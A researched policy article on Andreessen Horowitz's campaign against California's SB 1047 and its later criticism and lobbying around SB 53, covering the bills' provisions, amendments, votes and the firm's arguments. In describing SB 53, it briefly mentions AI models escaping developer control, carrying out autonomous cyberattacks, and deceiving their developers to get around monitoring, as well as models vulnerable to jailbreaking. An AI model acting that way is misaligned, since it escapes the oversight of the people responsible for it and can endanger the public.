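# Andreessen Horowitz's opposition to California's SB 53, 2025

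## The 2024 fight over SB 1047 and the bill that followed

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law that requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety information and report serious incidents to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Its author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's first attempt, a stricter bill called SB 1047, exactly a year before signing SB 53. Andreessen Horowitz, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, was among the loudest opponents of SB 1047. It went on to criticise SB 53 and to press Congress to stop states from regulating how companies build AI models.

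Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded the firm, also known as a16z, in 2009. As a venture capital firm, it raises money from investors to buy stakes in young companies, so it has a direct interest in the rules those companies face. In August 2024 it reported more than $35 billion in committed capital and holdings in nearly 100 AI developers. *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2026) reports that it managed $90 billion by February 2026. Two of its general partners, Anjney Midha and Martin Casado, made the public case against SB 1047, and its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, made the legal case. Its chief lobbyist in Washington is Collin McCune. Bloomberg Law (2026), which carried the same article, described McCune as the first person outside the White House whom its top officials call when weighing moves on AI.

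### What SB 1047 would have required

Wiener published an outline in September 2023 and introduced SB 1047 the following February. By the summer, the bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. According to Wiener, no publicly released model had yet reached that threshold.

A developer of such a model would have had to write a safety and security protocol before training began and build in a way to shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to assess the risks and adopt reasonable safeguards, subject to outside audit. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote in its July analysis of SB 53 that SB 1047 would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and set up a state Board of Frontier Models. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported in *Gavin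 Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* that the attorney general could have held developers liable if models they directly controlled caused harm or imminent threats to public safety.

### a16z's campaign

The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 on 21 May 2024, and a16z's public campaign intensified over the following weeks. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an edited podcast interview that the firm published on 19 June, Midha (2024) argued that lawmakers should target people who misuse models rather than the models themselves. "There should be zero liability at the model layer," Midha said. Midha also argued that large companies had the lawyers and lobbyists to shape vague definitions in their favour, while startups would have to leave the state.

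Midha also argued that the computing threshold would soon cover small developers, because computing gets cheaper and algorithms get more efficient. But more efficient algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing, so more of those models would stay under a fixed threshold. Cheaper computing also does little to support his argument once a model must also cost $100 million to be covered. Midha's better point about the dollar figure was that nobody had settled which expenses, such as staff salaries, data and failed runs, count as training costs.

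The interview ended with instructions. Listeners should read the bill, phone their Assembly member to ask for a no vote, and post about it online. The firm put up a campaign website as well, which the newsletter From the New World, itself opposed to the bill, called an "opposition landing site". It also published an open letter warning that the bill would "stifle open-source AI", as Fortune (2024) reported. (Open-source developers, in this debate, are those who publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to use and modify.)

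Andreessen Horowitz also hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist, according to *Lies and deception*, a sharply critical article co-written by the journalist Garrison Lovely. The article does not name the adviser. The news story *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) reports more broadly that opponents of the bill hired prominent lobbying firms, some of whose principals had ties to Newsom.

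### The charge that the campaign misled

Wiener replied on 1 July in a letter to a16z and Y Combinator, a startup incubator running its own campaign. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), he accused the two firms of "highly inflammatory distortions" and went through them one at a time. Ramaswamy answered for Andreessen Horowitz (2024) in a fourteen-page letter dated 2 August, rejecting the description of the firm as fearmongers. Only part of the quarrel was a real dispute about drafting.

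Midha made the plainest misstatement, claiming that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for hazardous purposes. The bill required "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. Ramaswamy quotes this definition in his letter to complain that it is vague, but neither defends nor withdraws Midha's claim.

a16z's warning that the bill would impose civil "and in some cases criminal" liability on developers is harder to judge on the criminal side. Wiener called it misleading because only people who deliberately lied to the government would face prosecution. Ramaswamy noted that the bill required developers, including startups, to certify their assessment of possible critical harms under penalty of perjury, and argued that an officer who left out some remote danger might be held responsible. The bill did therefore create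 criminal exposure, but Ramaswamy conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct. Midha had also talked about criminal liability for what downstream users do with a model, which is different from liability for signing a false certificate.

The bill's text gave some support to a16z's objection to the shutdown requirement, which critics called a "kill switch". A developer cannot recall weights it has already published, so a duty to be able to shut down every copy would make open release very hard. Wiener maintained that the duty covered only models in the developer's control, and he had amended the bill to make this clear. Ramaswamy argued that the words about control applied to modified versions of a model and not to the original. *Lies and deception* treats the open-source claim as simply false. That seems too strong for the early August text, though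 it is fair for the bill that reached Newsom, if the Los Angeles Times described it correctly.

Wiener argued that the bill's $100 million training-cost threshold excluded startups by definition. Ramaswamy countered that many AI startups, including several in a16z's portfolio, had raised well over that sum to train models. This is true, although such large sums are unusual for startups in general. The letter's other evidence is weaker. The bill also covered developers who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model (train it further for their own purpose). Ramaswamy wrote that at least three existing models already exceeded this figure: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and OpenAI's GPT-4. None came from a small company, and the comparison used each model's total training computation, whereas the clause counted only the computation spent on fine-tuning.

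The letter went beyond rebuttal. Its main further arguments were these:

- The bill would burden trade between states far beyond any local benefit, and so violate the dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional doctrine that limits such state laws.
- Federal law already punishes the worst outcomes, such as building biological weapons or mounting large cyberattacks, so a law aimed at AI adds cost and little protection.
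- Rules on developers, as opposed to rules on products that reach consumers, would break with the way the United States has regulated software and would drive developers out of California.

Wiener had asked both firms for detailed proposals to improve the bill. Ramaswamy offered further talks but no alternative wording.

Two weeks later Wiener made concessions anyway. The amendments of 15 August removed the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division, a proposed regulator that a16z had attacked for its unchecked discretion. Bustamante, in a note for the European Audiovisual Observatory, attributes the changes to industry advice in general. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate then approved it 30 to 9.

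Martin Casado of a16z claimed a large part in the resistance to SB 1047. "In that case I was actually driving the conversation," he told an audience in December 2024, adding that a venture capitalist has an obvious bias and should not be in that role, as Brice (2024) reported in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*. But more than 150 organisations and individuals opposed the bill, outnumbering supporters by over three to one, according to *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California* (Pluribus News). Opponents included Google, Meta, OpenAI, members of Congress and the mayor of San Francisco. Supporters included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and, after the August amendments, Anthropic, which gave a qualified endorsement.

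### The veto and the working group

Newsom had reason to listen to the industry, which provides a large share of California's income tax revenue, and he said that September that California dominated AI and should not lose its edge. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) gave narrower reasons. He objected that SB 1047 selected models by their cost and computing power rather than their risk. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards even to a large system's basic functions.

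Newsom's reasons partly overlapped with a16z's, especially his distrust of computing thresholds. But he made no constitutional argument, agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. His veto rejected SB 1047's design but left room for a different AI safety law.

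The same day, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts to help design one, according to *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (California Governor's Office, 2024): Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Supporters of SB 1047 were suspicious. Li had spoken out against the bill and had her own AI company, in which a16z had invested, according to *Lies and deception*. Li replied that it would be odder to leave out people who build AI, given how much access the largest companies already had.

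The group's work did not bear out those suspicions. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the California Governor's Office (2025) released on 17 June 2025, endorsed no particular bill but recommended an approach it called "trust, but verify". The report also found that evidence of models contributing to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons risks had grown since the March 2025 draft. Wiener then built SB 53 around the report, as the Office of Senator Scott Wiener described that September in *What They Are Saying*.

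### SB 53 as enacted

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the developer's later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers.

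The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also happen in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or it escapes the control of its developer or user.

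Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model. The report need only give a website address, a contact method, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the law exempts statements that were reasonable and in good faith. Each must also report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Critical safety incidents include loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially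 raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

A developer above the $500 million line must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". It describes, among other things, how the company decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what it does then, how it protects unreleased weights and how it uses outside evaluators. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. Its transparency reports must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, by default every three months, of any assessments of risk from its internal use of models. The law holds each developer to the framework it wrote and sets no safety standard of its own.

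The act's whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Frontier developers may not silence or punish these employees for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or the responsible people inside the company about a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

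The civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large frontier developers, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A smaller frontier developer that skips its transparency report breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under this clause, though its employees can still sue it for retaliation.

The least certain part of the act is CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and others who cannot afford their own. The act provides for a 14-member consortium to design the cluster and report by 1 January 2027, but that whole section has no effect until the Legislature appropriates money for it.

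SB 53 omits most of what a16z attacked in SB 1047 in 2024: the shutdown duty, the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, the new state board and the liability for harm. It keeps the computing threshold, even though that was Newsom's first objection to SB 1047. The Legislature partly acknowledged the problem in its findings, which note that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and may then need further legislation. Until then, the Department of Technology must advise each year on whether to change the definitions.

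### How the bill changed on the way

In early 2025, SB 53 contained only whistleblower protection and CalCompute. The Senate passed this version by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May. Wiener added the transparency rules in July, after the working group had reported, so the unanimous vote is little evidence of support for them.

On 16 July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection strengthened the bill by adding 24-hour reports and, from 2030, yearly independent audits. It also introduced a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare smaller startups. The amendments of 5 September then weakened the bill "to address opposition concerns", as the committee explained in its second analysis (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

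| Provision | Before 5 September 2025 | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue line for a large developer | $100 million | $500 million |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Power to redefine who is covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, on yearly advice |

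The loss of the audit requirement probably matters most. A large developer must still describe how it uses outside evaluators and disclose how far they were involved, but the act does not require it to use any. The "verify" in the working group's phrase therefore depends largely on the company's own account, incident reports and whistleblowers.

Some of the changes tightened the bill. The July text set the threshold for catastrophic risk at 100 people killed or seriously injured, and the final law lowers it to 50. The September amendments also added developers with enough computing power to train a frontier model but less than $100 million in revenue, whom the committee's July version had left out. These developers must now produce the short transparency report and the incident reports.

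The Assembly passed this version 59 to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate agreed 29 to 8 the next day, according to the roll calls in PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It overrides local rules on the same subject adopted since the start of 2025, and under its own terms it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

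## What the public record shows of a16z's lobbying on SB 53

a16z fought SB 1047 in public, but it left far fewer traces on SB 53. The firm is missing from the Legislature's lists of opponents, and the reports that it worked against the bill are vague or second-hand. Either it mostly stayed out or it lobbied in private, and California's disclosure rules make the two hard to tell apart.

### Who registered a position

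In the first half of 2025, the bill contained only whistleblower protection and CalCompute, so a16z had little to oppose. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) noted in *SB 53*, its analysis for a hearing on 8 April, that it had received no timely opposition. Three Senate committees passed the bill that spring by votes of 13 to 0, 13 to 0 and 6 to 0, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025). Little can be inferred from a16z's silence at this stage, since nobody else had objected in time either.

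Wiener added the transparency rules in July, and trade groups were soon writing to object. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the bill's critics in its analysis of 11 September:

- Opposed: the Business Software Association, the Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association, the Los Angeles County Business Federation and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group.
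- Opposed unless amended: the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, the Insights Association and TechNet.

These are registered positions, meaning each organisation had formally told the committee where it stood. Neither list includes a16z or the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group that a16z backs. Both are also missing from the opponents that Senate staff had verified two days earlier.

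All nine critics are business associations. No AI company opposed the bill under its own name, and Anthropic supported it. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the 5 September amendments. That could explain an outdated position, but a16z had been able to register an initial position since July.

Nobody from a16z or the American Innovators Network spoke at the committee's hearing on 11 September either. In the transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), lobbyists for four of the nine associations spoke briefly, mostly to thank Wiener for his work and refer to their letter. When the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, then asked why the large platforms had taken no position, Wiener replied, "I can't speak for them."

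### What a lobbying report leaves out

An organisation can lobby on a California bill without registering a position. Companies that employ lobbyists must file regular reports with the state, which publishes them on its Cal-Access website. In each report, a company must list the bills it lobbied on, the agencies it lobbied and its total lobbying payments, but it does not have to state its position on any bill or divide the payments between bills.

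California Target Book's *California Legislature · 2025-2026 Regular Session* reproduces a typical entry from a report that the Green Building Initiative filed for the second quarter of 2026. The entry lists the governor's office, the Legislature, two state agencies and three bill numbers, but not which of the bills the organisation supported.

Google's conduct in 2025 is an example of what can lie behind such an entry. The company took no public position on AB 566, a bill requiring web browsers to offer a setting that tells websites not to share personal data. But according to The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill, officially*, it emailed small business owners asking them to sign a petition against the bill. The petition carried the name of the Connected Commerce Council, which Google helps fund. The bill's author learned of the emails from a reporter.

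Google had registered to lobby on 17 California bills that year and had stated a position on one. It also reported paying almost $100,000 to the California Chamber of Commerce and $2,500 to TechNet, both of which openly opposed AB 566. The chamber's spokesperson declined to answer a question about the payments.

The chamber and TechNet also criticised SB 53, so a company that wanted the bill changed could have left the public arguing to them. Google's behaviour shows only that a company's absence from a committee's list does not settle whether it lobbied. It is not evidence of what a16z did.

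a16z's own Cal-Access reports for 2025 would show which lobbying firms it paid, how much it paid them and whether it named SB 53. Without those reports in hand, any figure for its state lobbying that year would be a guess. Even with them, the amount spent on this one bill would stay unknown. The same limit applies to the company totals in CalMatters' *Big tech spends big in California*, such as $200,000 in a year for the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

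Accounts of the earlier fight over SB 1047 often say a16z spent $39,750 on that bill in the second quarter of 2024. If that figure comes from a quarterly state report, it is the firm's total for every bill and agency it lobbied in those three months, not just SB 1047.

Letters to legislators would be more informative because they do contain positions and arguments, but California does not require the Legislature to put them all online. In June 2026, lawmakers rejected two bills that would have required this, as Cai (2026) reported in *California Lawmakers Reject Lobbying Transparency Bills to Explore Other Options*.

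According to some reporting, the industry argued against SB 53 in private. In early September 2025, *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, named a16z among the loud opponents of SB 1047. It said such opponents had adapted their complaints to the new bill, arguing that SB 53 would create needless paperwork, expose trade secrets and add to a patchwork of state laws. Transformer had heard that they were making these points "mostly" in Wiener's office rather than in opinion articles.

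The article's "they" is most naturally read as including a16z, but it covers a whole group of opponents that also included Y Combinator and the Chamber of Progress. The article's source is anonymous, and it does not place anyone from a16z at a particular meeting. The account fits the sparse hearing and is fairly good evidence of the industry's general approach, but it is only suggestive about a16z in particular.

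### The American Innovators Network

a16z had another way to take part. On 2 April 2025 it and Y Combinator, together with the technology companies Anyscale, Exowatt and Sourcegraph, launched the American Innovators Network. Axios' *Little Tech launches new policy coalition* (2025) described it as a coalition of AI startups and entrepreneurs that wanted more say in Washington. Its first executive director was Vanessa Day, a former adviser to the Republican politician Paul Ryan and a vice president at the consultancy Targeted Victory.

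In its launch notice, the American Innovators Network promised to represent only "Little Tech", a16z's name for startups and small technology companies, and listed a16z first among its partners. a16z was still a partner in April 2026, when the network announced that it had more than doubled in size. In its announcements, the network does not disclose how much a16z contributes or who decides which bills to fight. Its lobbying is therefore lobbying by a group that a16z backs, not by a16z itself.

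The network reported $40,000 of state lobbying in California in the first half of 2025, according to *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech’s Super PAC Surge*, a newsletter from The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that campaigns against large technology companies. TechNet and the Chamber of Progress each reported about $200,000 in the same period. Over about three months that summer, the network also spent over $50,000 on more than 90 digital ads aimed at Californians.

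These sums do not measure how hard the network fought SB 53. The Tech Oversight Project published them to support a different bill, AB 1064, on children's use of chatbots. The lobbying totals cover every bill and stop at the end of June, before Wiener had added the transparency rules. The lobbying reports for July to September matter most for SB 53, but companies had not yet filed them when the newsletter came out.

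### The campaign against New York's RAISE Act

The network's opposition was much easier to see in New York. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, passed the state legislature in June 2025 and then waited for Governor Kathy Hochul's decision. Like SB 53, it required safety plans and incident reports, but the version that passed was stricter. It barred developers from releasing a model if their own tests showed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It applied to developers based on their training spending rather than revenue, so it could cover a well-funded startup that had not sold anything yet.

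That month the network sent legislators a memo against RAISE and other AI bills. In it, the network claimed to support regulating "genuinely high-risk AI applications" but argued that these bills went far beyond that, according to City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) reports that by August a16z and Y Combinator were backing a lobbying push for a veto.

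Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* put the network's spending against AI regulation in New York at $300,000 or more for the year. State records showed contracts worth over $250,000 with lobbying firms. One contract covered "hyperlocal activation services", which included online petitions and recruiting local people to speak up. The network also spent more than $100,000 on digital ads about RAISE and other New York bills. Almost $60,000 of this went to Google ads against RAISE, which people saw more than six million times. Some of its Facebook ads offered a form letter to send to the governor.

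Bores said he had shown drafts of the bill to the top AI companies it would affect and that some had engaged in detail. He complained that "venture capital groups in California" had declined to propose edits and were now among those spending the most to defeat it. a16z fits that description, but he did not name the firm.

The New York campaign seems to have been several times larger than the one in California, although the figures cover different periods and include work on other bills. One plausible reason is that opponents had more to object to in RAISE. By late June, RAISE also needed only the governor's signature, while SB 53 was still a whistleblower bill.

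Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 despite the push for a veto. She had first sent legislators a draft that replaced their whole text with wording taken almost entirely from SB 53, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*. OpenAI and Leading the Future, a super PAC that a16z helps to fund, had lobbied her to align the bill with SB 53. Bores and Gounardes resisted and kept stronger provisions on accountability and liability, according to the same article.

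### Who shaped the September amendments

The amendments of 5 September weakened SB 53, so any success a16z had in lobbying on the bill should appear there. Wiener told the Assembly committee that the changes followed intensive work with "stakeholders including the administration". Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, gave a similar account. Neither said which companies had taken part.

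When San Francisco Public Press asked, Wiener said he could not recall the details, and his office later declined to name those involved. The Senate Rules Committee released letters that organisations had sent to other committees, but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff. It relied on an exemption that allows, but does not require, it to withhold such records. Wiener's staff confirmed that he had talked with TechNet before the vote and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance".

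| Organisation | Registered position, 11 September 2025 | Other evidence of involvement in SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| TechNet | Opposed unless amended | Joint letter, testimony, confirmed talks with Wiener |
| Anthropic | Support | Support letter, confirmed technical assistance |
| OpenAI | None | Letter to Newsom in August |
| American Innovators Network | None | Statement after the signing |
| a16z | None | Second-hand report without details |

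The amendments offer some clues. Their narrower whistleblower protection matches what the trade groups and the largest developers wanted. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer and Communications Industry Association argued in their joint letter that existing law already protected AI workers. Sunny Gandhi of Encode told San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm that whistleblowers could do by revealing proprietary information.

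Transformer reported that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, made the company's main request to Newsom in writing on 11 August. He asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's rules if they signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final act contains a similar but much weaker provision. The Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of California's incident-reporting rules if it is at least as strict.

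The higher revenue threshold is the change that best fits a16z's interests. It spared mid-sized AI companies, the kind a venture capital firm might own a stake in, from the heavier duties. The trade groups had not asked for this change. In their letter, they objected to any threshold based on a developer's size, arguing that small companies can build dangerous models too, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example.

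This is still weak evidence. Wiener had his own reasons to protect startups, and told the committee that he did not want to place the same obligations on them as on Google, Meta or OpenAI. The same amendments also added a requirement that some smaller developers publish a short transparency report, which a16z had no obvious reason to want.

The most direct claim about a16z is one sentence in San Francisco Public Press, which mentions a Rolling Stone report that "the company worked to weaken California's SB 53 as well". The preceding sentence names a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as funders of Leading the Future, so "the company" is most likely a16z. The article does not describe any meeting or any change the firm requested. It is reasonable to believe a16z lobbied on the bill, but there is no good evidence that it secured a particular amendment. The evidence for TechNet's influence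 is clearly stronger, since Wiener's staff confirmed the talks.

### Passage and signing

The Assembly committee approved the amended bill on 11 September by 12 votes to 1, and both houses passed it within two days. The final Assembly vote was 59 to 7. Some accounts give it as 45 to 7, a count the Senate Rules Committee printed before the roll call was available.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September. Anthropic had already explained its support in a letter to the Assembly committee. It would have preferred a federal law, but argued that AI would keep advancing before Washington agreed on one. It wrote that the bill would legally require practices that Anthropic and other leading developers already followed, and that without such a law companies might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

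The American Innovators Network responded on 30 September with *“Little Tech” Responds to Governor Newsom Signing SB 53 Into Law* (2025). In it, Vanessa Day said the network shared the bill's aim of making AI more transparent. She objected to states regulating AI "at the model level", which she said could leave startups with 50 different sets of rules, and called for a federal framework instead. She did not name any requirement in SB 53 that the network wanted removed.

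## a16z's arguments against the law and how they hold up

When Newsom signed SB 53, Collin McCune, a16z's head of government affairs, said it had "thoughtful provisions that account for the distinct needs of startups", presumably including the $500 million revenue threshold. But he said that by regulating how companies develop AI, the law risked "squeezing out startups, slowing innovation, and entrenching the biggest players". *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025) also quotes his call for the federal government to lead in governing the national AI market.

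The firm makes its fuller case in posts on its website. In the most detailed, *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, its head of AI policy, Matt Perault, and its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, argue that several state AI bills go beyond what the Constitution allows. They published it on 2 September 2025, eleven days before SB 53 cleared the Legislature, but never mention that bill. Their examples are New York's RAISE Act, Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and AB 1018, a California bill requiring developers to test for discriminatory effects. Only some of their objections apply to SB 53.

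### Regulating uses instead of models

McCune argued that states should "target harmful uses through consumer protection laws" and should "not dictate how technologists build technology". *California Builds AI Regulatory Regime*, which quotes these remarks, similarly argues that nobody knows what a model will be used for until someone builds an application, so a burden on the model also limits the good it might do.

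Perault and Ramaswamy also argue that laws against fraud or discrimination stay useful as technology changes, while technical rules quickly become outdated. They cite a 1998 child safety law that lists fax as a valid way to give consent. They add that a small company that has to assess catastrophic harms may neglect routine safety problems that affect more people, and that a malicious developer could complete every required procedure and still release something dangerous.

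This argument works well when a person misuses a tool, since fraud law applies to a fraudster whatever software they used. It is much weaker for some of the harms SB 53 covers, such as autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control, which need not involve a human wrongdoer. Punishing someone after a disaster is also a poor substitute for preventing it, and much of the information that could help prevent one, such as test results and how well unreleased weights are secured, is held by the company.

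"Dictate" is also too strong, because SB 53 lets each large developer write its own framework. The law does regulate development to some extent, since the framework must cover internal use and the protection of unreleased weights, but it does not prescribe how to train a model.

Perault and Ramaswamy's complaint about paperwork is harder to dismiss. They write that no provision of RAISE or AB 1018 strengthens protection against unsafe or harmful use. This seems inconsistent with their own description of RAISE, which would have required "appropriate safeguards" and could have blocked the release of a dangerous model, a power they also object to. The complaint fits SB 53 better, since that law has no power to block a release.

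Some supporters of stricter regulation agree that SB 53 is weak on this point. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could find a substantial catastrophic risk in a deployed system and have no duty under the act to reduce it. This is slightly overstated, because a large developer must describe how it applies safeguards and then follow that description, though it can choose to promise very little. If disclosure alone achieves little, lawmakers could drop it or add real safety duties, and a16z's argument does not show why dropping it would be better.

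### What the law would cost a startup

Perault and Ramaswamy argue that large companies can absorb compliance costs because they have hundreds or thousands of lawyers, while a startup may not have a general counsel. They cite a study that found small companies' profits fell by 12% after Europe's privacy law was enacted, compared with less than 5% for large ones.

Fixed costs do weigh more on small companies. But Europe's privacy law applies to small businesses as well as large ones, and SB 53 places its expensive duties only on companies with high revenue. Three hypothetical companies show the difference:

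| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | Below 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| Revenue last year | Any amount | $50 million | $600 million |
| Report at each release | None | Basic facts about the model | Basic facts, risk assessment results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Critical safety incidents | No duty | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Same as B |
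| Frontier AI framework | None | None | Write, publish, follow and review yearly |
| Risk from internal use | No duty | No duty | Send the state summaries, normally every three months |
| Whistleblowers | No duty under this act | No retaliation or gagging; tell covered staff their rights | Same as B, plus an anonymous channel with monthly updates |
| Civil penalty under the act | None | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

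Company A has no obligations under SB 53, even if it earns billions. Company B must also avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but its release report could be a single web page. Its largest compliance task would probably be working out how to recognise and report an incident.

Few startups are likely to be in Company B's position, because training at this scale is expensive. For a rough, illustrative estimate, suppose a chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, achieves 40% of that in practice and rents for $2 an hour.

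- **Computing time:** 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.
- **Cost:** 69 million chip-hours × $2 = about $139 million.

Salaries, data and failed runs would cost extra. The estimate is close to one from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which put the cost at about $155 million in 2024. But according to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), the think tank projected that the cost could fall to $31 million by 2029.

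Midha's 2024 warning about cheaper computing is stronger against SB 53 than it was against SB 1047. SB 53 has no minimum training cost, so falling prices could bring more startups under it, though they would face Company B's duties rather than Company C's.

The act is less clear about startups that fine-tune someone else's frontier model. The more natural reading is that a startup counts only its own computing, because the act defines a frontier developer by the computing that "the person has used, or intends to use". The Legislature's stated aim of sparing smaller companies behind the frontier supports this reading. But the act also counts the computing used for "the original training run" along with any later fine-tuning, which might mean that a small modification of a frontier model makes a startup a frontier developer. Even then, a startup with revenue below $500 million would have only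 Company B's duties.

The revenue test includes a company's affiliates, and Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* warns that these could include major investors. The act defines an affiliate by control but does not define control. A venture capital firm's ordinary minority stake would probably not count as control. A controlling stake could put Company B in Company C's position if the owner's revenue were high enough.

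Startups that the law doesn't cover may still be affected by it. Mintz's *California's SB 53 and Emerging AI Regulation* (2025), written for founders and investors, predicts that customers and buyers will add safety requirements similar to the law's to their procurement checklists, contracts and due diligence. This is probably the strongest argument for a16z's claim about small companies, although it is a law firm's forecast and doesn't measure costs.

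The trade groups that criticised SB 53 made the opposite complaint, that it spared smaller developers whose models might also be dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives some support to this view, noting that DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell below the computing threshold, even though US government tests found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Lawmakers could not satisfy both complaints and chose to spare small companies, so the law's direct costs fall mainly on the large firms that a16z says it would entrench.

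### Fifty sets of rules

McCune's other main objection was that SB 53 set a precedent for states to take the lead, creating "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes". McCune told Reuters this was the law's "biggest danger", and Government Technology's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reproduces the remarks. The modest cost of SB 53 itself does not resolve this objection, since later laws could be stricter or just different.

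The R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* counts more than 1,200 state AI laws proposed in 2025, of which over 180 passed. But these totals cover AI laws of every kind. Perault and Ramaswamy themselves say that many state AI laws address harmful local uses and raise no Commerce Clause concerns.

The laws most like SB 53 are fewer and fairly similar to one another. New York based much of its final RAISE Act on SB 53, and Illinois's SB 315 also requires published safety frameworks, according to the law firm Akerman. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that frontier AI rules broadly agree but still differ in their definitions and scope.

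If all 50 states copied SB 53 exactly, Company A would still have no obligations. Company B could use one web page for every state's release report, but might have to notify 50 agencies after an incident. Compliance costs would rise if states chose different thresholds, deadlines or definitions of an incident. A single federal standard would therefore help frontier developers most.

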